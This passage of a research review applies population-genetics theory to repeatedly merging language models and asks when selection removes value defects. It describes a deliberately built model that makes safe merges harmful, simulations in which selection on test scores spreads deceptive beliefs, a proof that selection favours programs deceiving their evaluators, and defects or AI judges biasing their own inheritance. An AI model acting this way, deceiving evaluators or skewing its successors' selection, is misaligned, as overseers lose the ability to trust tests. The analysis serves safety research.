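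Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interactions between weight changes directly. For each possible next word (strictly, a token), they predicted its probability in the merged model as

p_predicted ∝ p_A × p_B / p_0

where p_A and p_B are its probabilities with each weight change alone and p_0 is its probability in the base model. This is the same no-epistasis prediction that geneticists make on the logarithmic scale. They then divided the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities by the merged model's total shift from the base.

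On programming prompts, this ratio was about 0.4% for a programming adapter combined with a random weight change, 2.5% for programming with mathematics, and 8.5% for programming with safety. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two programming adapters that differed only in their random seed. Two such adapters should be functionally compatible, so a large interaction is not evidence of harm. Zhu and colleagues note that applying the same change twice also exposes the curvature in its dose-response. Mistaking that curvature for an interaction is the confusion between dominance and epistasis described earlier.

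The interaction also depended on the prompts' subject and template. With the sizes of the weight changes equalised, the programming and safety adapters interacted more than the programming and mathematics adapters, by 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts but only 0.1 on mathematical ones. On another set of programming prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 when those prompts were put into the template used to train the adapters, and grew to 12.5 in a chat template not used in their training. A companion study attributes the reduction to the adapters' stronger separate effects in the training template, which make the interaction relatively smaller without removing it.

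| Study | Outcome | Best predictor found | Did weight similarity or distance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilestro | Accuracy lost by merged language models | Parents' disagreement on the same questions | Not detectably |
| Cao and colleagues | Accuracy lost by merged language models | Distance between internal states | Not detectably |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy kept by merged image classifiers | Distance between gradients | A little |
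| Zhu and colleagues | Interaction between weight changes in language models | Kinds of task combined | No |

All four studies suggest that how two models respond to inputs matters more than how far apart their weights are. But they measure different outcomes, and Gilestro knows of no study besides his own that controls for shared training data. None of the four tests whether a merge creates a value defect.

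### Can safe parents produce an unsafe merge?

Roy and colleagues make the clearest claim that two sound models can merge into a faulty one, but the evidence they cite doesn't seem to establish that safe parents produce unsafe merges by accident. They cite a 2024 study by Hammoud's team, which seems to have included a misaligned parent, as the last section explained. They also cite a survey from the same year, but by their summary it makes a weaker claim, that merging tends to cause uncontrolled shifts in safety behaviour.

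There is also some evidence that sound models can stay safe when merged. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes ten merges, one for each pair of five specialists fine-tuned from safety-trained models. The merged models complied with almost none of the researchers' plainly harmful requests. This was an easy test because the requests were not disguised, and it covers only average results for ordinary skills.

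However, a model can be deliberately built to cause this fault. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes such a model, which refuses harmful requests on its own but, when merged with other safe models, produces one that gives harmful responses in up to 85.4% of cases. Weight changes can therefore be safe alone but dangerous together, though the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such changes.

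Choudhary and colleagues merged a harm-grading model with a refusing one, which comes closer to an accidental conflict between values. Refusal dominated in most of the merges, but not when they gave both models the same amount of training data and merged them with DARE-TIES. That merged model graded only 20.0% of prompts correctly and refused 29.2% of jailbreaks, while each parent scored 77.0% on its own task. It had lost most of both behaviours, and it refused about as many jailbreaks as the original model did before fine-tuning (28.7%).

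This shows that two kinds of safety training can fail when combined, but not that two generally safe models can produce an unsafe one, because each parent was good at only one of the two tasks. The damage was also hard to locate. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the attention heads that grading had needed, but those heads no longer did the job. The model made by plain averaging also depended on eight heads that neither parent had needed.

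Merging can also damage the text a model produces. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, merged models to suit a range of human preferences, using three merge methods and sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that some passages could degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve. This is a fault of competence, not values, but a developer who selects merged models by average score could easily keep a model that has it.

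### Would conflicting values behave like conflicting conventions?

Suppose one developer trains a model to keep a user's secret even when the secret puts somebody else at risk, and another developer trains a model to warn the person in danger. Each model is sound by its own developer's standard. Merging them might cause the same damage as merging two models that sort lists in opposite directions, but this is a conjecture, not a finding of the studies above.

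If it did, the merged model would handle such cases worse than either parent. It might keep the secret under one wording of the dilemma and reveal it under another, or reveal it to someone who isn't in danger. Users would then have neither the confidentiality the first developer intended nor the protection the second intended.

The comparison may not hold, because averaging two values might produce a defensible position between keeping every secret and reporting every risk, whereas a list has no sensible order halfway between ascending and descending. The more strongly trained value might also override the other, as refusal did in most of Choudhary's merges. But values probably affect many more answers than a sorting convention does, so a conflict between them could do wider damage.

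To test the conjecture, experimenters could train two models on the same dilemmas with opposite answers, and a control pair on the same dilemmas with matching answers. The control is necessary because shared prompts make weight changes similar even without conflict. They would then merge each pair and ask the merged models about every dilemma in several wordings and formats, some unlike the training format, and count how often the answers matched either parent's and stayed consistent. If the conflicting merge were only a compromise, its answers should be moderate but stable. The experimenters would also have to decide which values the merged model is meant to have, because otherwise no answer counts as a defect.

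### What hidden incompatibilities mean for purging

Testing parents one at a time can't find a fault that exists only in their combination. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability, or how well knowledge survives merging, as a trait of a single weight change. If that is right, developers could screen out fragile parents before merging. Zhou and colleagues dispute this because they found that success also depends on the partner and the merge method. Either way, a parent whose skills survive merging well could still contribute to a harmful combination.

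Comparing parents in pairs sometimes works for skills. When Cao's team replaced one badly matched task in a group of eight, the worst loss fell from 71% to 18% or 19%. But 100 models form 4,950 pairs, and disagreement between two parents predicts damage only roughly. Developers would also have to question the parents on the subjects where they disagree, and may not know those subjects in advance.

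Testing the merged models is more reliable, and it can purge some incompatibilities if offspring inherit each change whole. Suppose 60% of offspring carry change A and 10% carry change B, independently, and only the combination is harmful. The 6% with both fail the test. Among the rest, the share with A falls from 60% to 57%, and the share with B falls from 10% to 4%. Selection thus removes the rarer change first, even though it is harmless alone, and once that change is gone the fault can't return. If developers discard the failed merge but keep merging the same two parents, the fault will come back each time.

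New merges can also combine changes that have never been in the same model. In Kondrashov's theory, recombination only redistributes existing mutations, so the theory doesn't account for faults that merging creates. Let c be the average number of new faults that each merge creates, and suppose that descendants inherit them like other defects. In lineages that merge, the supply of defects then rises from U to U + c. With the strongest synergy that the quadratic fitness curve allows, recombination halves the load to (U + c)/2. The load without merging is U, so merging helps only if c is less than U. For example, if U is 0.5, merging lowers the load to 0.35 when c is 0.2 but raises it to 0.6 when c is 0.7. Nobody seems to have measured c for value defects, and Gilestro's results suggest that c depends less on how long the parents have trained apart than on how often they have learned contradictory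 answers.

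## What kind of selection lets repeated merging remove defects?

Repeated merging removes value defects most efficiently when developers reject every model that has more than a set number of them. This cutoff makes selection synergistic even if the harms simply add, so defects can be purged without making each other worse. But merged models still have to differ in how many defects they carry, and the test has to detect those defects. Detection may be the harder problem, because a defect can have no effect on whether a model is selected, or can even make selection more likely.

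### Pass marks

Suppose each defect adds four percentage points to a model's harmful-answer rate, whatever other defects it has, and a developer rejects every model with a rate above 20%. A model with five defects passes and a model with six fails. This is truncation selection, and in this example the synergy between defects comes entirely from the developer's rule.

Suppose also that the defects occur independently, so the number per merged model follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 4. The pass mark then rejects 21% of the models and lowers the average to 3.20. Selection without epistasis rejects the same share if each defect lowers a model's chance of being kept by about 6%, but it lowers the average only to 3.76 because many of the models it rejects have few defects.

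| Selection rule | Share rejected | Average defects in rejected models | Average defects in kept models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject models with more than five defects | 21% | 6.9 | 3.20 |
| The same rule with a blurred pass mark | 21% | 6.5 | 3.31 |
| Each defect lowers the chance of being kept by 6% | 21% | 4.9 | 3.76 |

In practice, the pass mark is blurred because the developer can sample only a limited number of answers. With 100 answers, the measured rate of a model at the 20% limit has a standard error of four percentage points, which equals the effect of one defect. In the table's second row, the chance of passing falls linearly over a range of four defects, or two standard deviations, and the rule keeps most of its advantage. This agrees with *Efficiency of truncation selection* (Crow and Kimura, 1979), which found more generally that truncation is the most efficient way to shift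 a trait in one direction, and that blurring the threshold over one or two standard deviations reduces that efficiency only slightly.

The advantage disappears if all the models carry the same number of defects. If each has four, they all pass and the average stays at four, while if each has six, they all fail and the developer has nothing left to merge. Repeated averaging moves a population towards this uniformity. After five rounds of random averaging without selection, the standard deviation of the total dose of defects falls from 2 to 0.35. Fewer than 1% of the models then exceed a total dose of five, although the average is still four.

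The pass mark also reduces variation in the number of defects. After the first test, no model has more than five, so if the developer only copies the survivors, a second test rejects none. If the developer instead recombines the survivors until the defects are independent again, some offspring have six or more, and the second test lowers the average from 3.20 to 2.79. A third round lowers it to 2.54. Each round removes fewer defects than the one before because fewer models exceed the limit. If training adds 0.41 new defects per model in each generation, the average before each test settles at 3.20.

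A developer who always rejects the worst 21%, instead of using a fixed limit, would lower the average from 3.20 to 2.49 in the second round. Rejecting by rank keeps working as the population improves, but the developer still discards about a fifth of the models, however good they become.

In Kondrashov's calculations, mutations accumulated below a fixed limit. *The evolution of tandem repeat sequences under partial selfing* reports a similar effect in simulations of repeated stretches of DNA that reduce fertility when there are too many. As the fertility curve approached a sudden step, both the average number of repeats and the variation in that number increased. Developers could respond by lowering the limit as the population improves.

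Developers can probably reject many merged models more easily than animals can lose many offspring. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per person per generation. Without epistasis, 89% of offspring would die, and each woman would need about 18 children to replace herself and a partner. Merged models take little time to make, so a developer could discard nine out of ten. Most of the effort would go into testing them all well enough to know which to discard.

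### Two ways for the number of defects to change

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the effect of selection from that of inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that we can apply to the number of defects, n:

change in average n = Cov(w/w̄, n) + average of (n′ − n)

Here w is a model's fitness, w̄ is the population's mean fitness, and n′ is the average number of defects in a model's offspring. The second average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. An offspring with two parents counts as half an offspring for each.

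The first term measures selection. It is negative if models with more defects are less likely to become parents, and it equals −0.80 in the first round of the pass-mark example. The second term measures how the number of defects changes from parent to offspring. It is zero if inheritance is fair and no new defects arise, and positive if training or merging adds defects.

Purging requires the first term, the covariance, to be negative and larger in magnitude than the second. Purging fails if the models don't vary or the test can't detect the defects, because the covariance is then zero. If selection rewards a defect, the covariance is positive and the defect spreads. Even effective selection can fail if a defect reaches more offspring than it would under fair inheritance.

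### When the test doesn't detect the defect

A test can miss a defect that its questions don't cover. As the dilution experiments showed, a merged model can pass a test of general questions and still give dangerous medical advice. Recombination doesn't solve this problem. If hidden defects occur independently of the ones the test detects, rejecting models for detectable defects leaves the average number of hidden ones unchanged.

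In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied tests that only partly reflect what a model does in the world. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs, each with an alignment signal (how well it scores on the test) and a true value (the good or harm it does). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. Models with higher test scores leave more copies.

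Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs depends on the correlation ρ between signal and value:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This gives 25% for ρ = 0, 10% for ρ = 0.8 and 0% for ρ = 1. When ρ was 0, selection raised the share to 35%, averaged over 50 runs. Selection favoured beliefs with positive signals, and about half of those were harmful.

The final test scores barely depended on the correlation ρ, staying between 0.39 and 0.43, while the true value rose from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told the harmful populations from the beneficial ones. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner, but the true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 at every strength tested.

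Eicher then drew the beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. Part of this increase may come from the definition of "deceptive", because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

Mutation gave selection more variation to act on but mainly improved the test scores. Under the strongest selection in this comparison, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. With mutation, true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058).

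When Eicher adapted the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs, true value fell by 0.060 compared with an unchanged test. Gradually improving the evaluator's ability to recognise true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Making both changes and adding mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test the three changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed.

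The models in these simulations only copy themselves and mutate, so there is no recombination. A test score is an average over beliefs, so the beliefs have no synergy. Recombination might separate a harmful belief that scores poorly from the well-scoring beliefs it spread with. It would not help against a harmful belief that scores well, and could help that belief spread by moving it into otherwise good models.

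### When selection rewards the defect

Harris's result applies to defects that increase an AI model's success. In his setup, AI programs design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. He assumes that fitness has an upper limit (bounded fitness) and that some minimum share of every program's offspring are exact copies that only ever copy themselves (η-locking). Under these conditions, he proves that the population's mean fitness approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach.

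He then writes fitness as the sum of a contribution from capability and a contribution from deceiving evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

If capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 2, the population's fitness approaches 12. This can happen only if both contributions approach their maximums, so selection produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently and that their contributions to fitness add together. If deception made it harder to design capable successors, the result might not hold.

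Harris's model excludes merging, but merging would probably not prevent this outcome. The programs already inherit capability and deception independently, so the best versions of both can occur in the same program. Recombination would more likely bring them together than keep them apart.

To reduce selection for deception, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the criteria, but deceiving human evaluators would bring no advantage. This only partly helps with purging. A mathematics test neither rewards nor penalises flattery, so the covariance goes from positive to zero. To remove the defect, the criterion would also have to penalise it.

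A low average number of defects may not be enough for safety. Harris points out that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, expected outcomes can still be terrible even when almost the whole population is close to maximum fitness. A developer who purges defects from a population would still need to check every model before deployment.

Gilestro simulated selection based on agreement. He let 60 agents, each with 12 genes, evolve for 80 generations on a landscape where a gene's effect depends on the others. An agent's score was

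g × true fitness + (1 − g) × agreement with the population

where g is the weight given to reality. When g was 0, the population converged on a shared answer with low true fitness. Gilestro notes that this arm fails by construction, because a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The result still applies to developers who use models from a population to judge one another. If most of the judges share a defect, a model without it may look like the faulty one, and selection will then remove the healthy model.

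He also ran the simulation with true fitness as the criterion but without recombination, and the population got stuck on inferior solutions. Without a rule to preserve diversity, it converged too early, also on a worse answer. Both failures occurred even though the agents' scores were accurate, so an accurate test isn't enough on its own. He did not vary the mutation rate or the method of selection, so the sizes of these effects may not generalise.

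### Defects that favour their own copying

Some genes spread because they bias inheritance, even though they harm the organism. Normally, each of an individual's two versions of a gene reaches half of its sperm or eggs, but in meiotic drive, one version reaches more than half. For example, a pair of linked genes can produce a poison that kills sperm and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying the pair.

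Suppose a rare driving gene reaches a share k of a carrier's offspring and lowers the carrier's fitness by a proportion s. Its frequency is multiplied by 2k(1 − s) each generation. Under fair inheritance, k is one half, so any harmful gene declines. If k is 0.9, the gene spreads even if it lowers fitness by 40%, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08. In the Price equation, the increase from biased inheritance then outweighs the decrease from selection.

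An equal average of two models is fair in this sense, because each parent contributes half of its weight change. But developers often choose the mixing weight by testing several. If a defect makes merges score better when its carrier contributes 70%, and the developer always chooses that weight, the total amount of the defect is multiplied by 1.4(1 − s) each generation. It would increase even at s = 0.25, where carriers are 25% less likely to become parents. Flattery could have this effect if the test rewards agreeable answers.

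The merge method could create a similar bias. A defect with an unusually large weight change might dominate the merged models, as refusal did in most of the merged models that Choudhary and colleagues made. The bias could arise more directly if AI models help to choose parents, judge merges or write training data, because a model could then favour offspring that resemble it. Harris's programs have this kind of influence, since humans control how much computing power they receive but not what successors they design.

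Genetic recombination offers some protection against drive because it can separate the poison gene from its antidote, and the poison then kills the sperm that carry it. Merging by blocks of weights might likewise break up a defect that depends on two distant parts of a network, but not one that lies within a single block. There seems to be no study of whether value defects bias their own inheritance in either way.

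### Six generations of merged language models

Gilestro's experiment with language models shows how repeated merging can fail even when developers measure the right trait. He started three lineages from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave each lineage one new skill per generation. The skills came from six public datasets, including science questions, reading comprehension and yes/no questions, and a program marked every answer right or wrong.

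In each generation, a lineage continued training its parent's adapter on 300 new examples and 150 examples of older skills, which kept the model from forgetting those skills. The lineages learned the same skills in different orders, so partners in early generations each had skills the other lacked. By the sixth generation, every lineage had learned all the skills.

Gilestro compared several rules for merging, each with three training seeds. For every merge, he tried mixing weights of 30%, 50% and 70%, chose the one that scored best on validation questions, and measured accuracy on separate test questions.

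| Rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through the second generation, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a model from another lineage | 0.27 |
| The same, with self-generated examples of older skills | 0.31 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge with another lineage did about as well as those that never merged, but then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Choosing the best mixing weight didn't prevent this, because every option was a merge. Adding the unchanged parent as an option was enough to avoid the collapse.

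Optional merging led early, with an accuracy of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for never merging, but the lead disappeared. Across three lineages and three seeds, the rule refused four of nine merges in the first generation and all nine in the sixth. Stopping merging after the second generation worked equally well, so the benefit seems to have come from when merging stopped, not from which merges the rule accepted.

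Gilestro expected lineages to refuse merges when their partners had little new to offer. To test this, he used a second curriculum in which partners had no new skills at the start, many in the middle and none at the end. Refusals still rose with each generation, from 44% to 89%. After he controlled for generation, refusals barely correlated with how much the partner had to offer (−0.07).

Conflicting answer formats didn't explain the timing of the collapse either, although his earlier experiments showed that they can make a single merge worse. Two of the datasets required different answers to similar questions ("yes" or "no" in one, "1" or "2" in the other), and he moved this pair to the first two generations or to the last two. With compulsory merging, the population collapsed both times, to 0.28 and 0.39. When the conflicting pair came last, the collapse began in the fourth generation,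 before either dataset had been introduced. The remaining possible explanations are the age of the adapters and the number of skills in each, which always increased together.

Merging with an ancestor did better than merging with a contemporary in every seed. An ancestor lacks its descendant's latest skills, but it hasn't learned anything in a way that conflicts with its descendant. Merging equally with an ancestor from three generations earlier could also halve the dose of every defect acquired since then, though older defects would remain. Merging with an ancestor dilutes recent skills too, which may be why it did much worse than never merging.

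### Why the experiment doesn't test purging

Gilestro tracked only skills, so a merge that improved reading comprehension but made the model more deceptive would have passed his test. The examples of older skills also restored useful abilities in every generation, whereas Kondrashov's theory assumes a steady supply of harmful changes.

The validation test might also have missed a small defect that did affect accuracy. It used 20 questions per skill and at most 120 in total. For a model that answers 70% of them correctly, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the rule couldn't reliably detect a loss of one or two points.

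The experiment does show that merging can do damage before it purges many defects. In the pass-mark example, three generations lowered the average number of defects only from 4 to 2.54, even with perfect recombination and an accurate count. When merging was compulsory, Gilestro's population started to collapse in the fourth generation. The comparison is rough, because he averaged weights and the example shuffles separate defects, but developers who merge repeatedly would need to test for lost skills as well as value defects.

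In these runs, every lineage survived whatever its score, so he repeated the experiment with selection between lineages. After each generation, he replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one. Accuracy rose faster at first, but the final levels hardly changed. Accuracy reached 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging, which was slightly behind in every seed.

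Selection didn't raise the final level, because the curriculum eventually taught every skill to every lineage. A single model that learned all six skills alone reached 0.80, which seems to be about as much as one adapter could hold. Once all the lineages were near 0.80, they differed too little for selection to have much effect. Selection against defects might have a more lasting effect if new defects kept arising at different times in different lineages. With only three lineages, though, chance would strongly influence which defects survived.

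### Conditions for purging

The table lists the conditions that repeated merging needs to purge defects. "Derived" means the condition follows from the mathematics, "simulated" means it held in a computer model, and "measured" means there is evidence for it from trained AI models.

| Condition | Evidence in general | Evidence for value defects |
|---|---|---|
| Merged models differ in how many defects they carry | Derived and simulated | Unknown. Plain averaging removes the differences, and it is unclear whether inheriting blocks of weights separates defects. |
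| Models with more defects are less likely to become parents | Derived and simulated | Unknown. Existing tests can miss narrow harm, and some may reward flattery or deception. |
| Selection is synergistic, if recombination is to help in a large population | Derived and simulated | Unknown for the harms themselves. Developers can create synergy with a pass mark. |
| Selection removes defects faster than training and merging add them | Derived | Unknown. Neither rate seems to have a published estimate. |
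| Defects don't favour their own inheritance strongly enough to outweigh selection | Derived | Unknown |
| The population keeps enough variety for selection to continue | Derived, simulated and measured. Merging made small image classifiers lose variety faster. | Unknown |
| Merged models keep their skills over several generations | Measured. Compulsory merging failed, while optional merging matched never merging. | Unknown whether defects would disappear before skills do |
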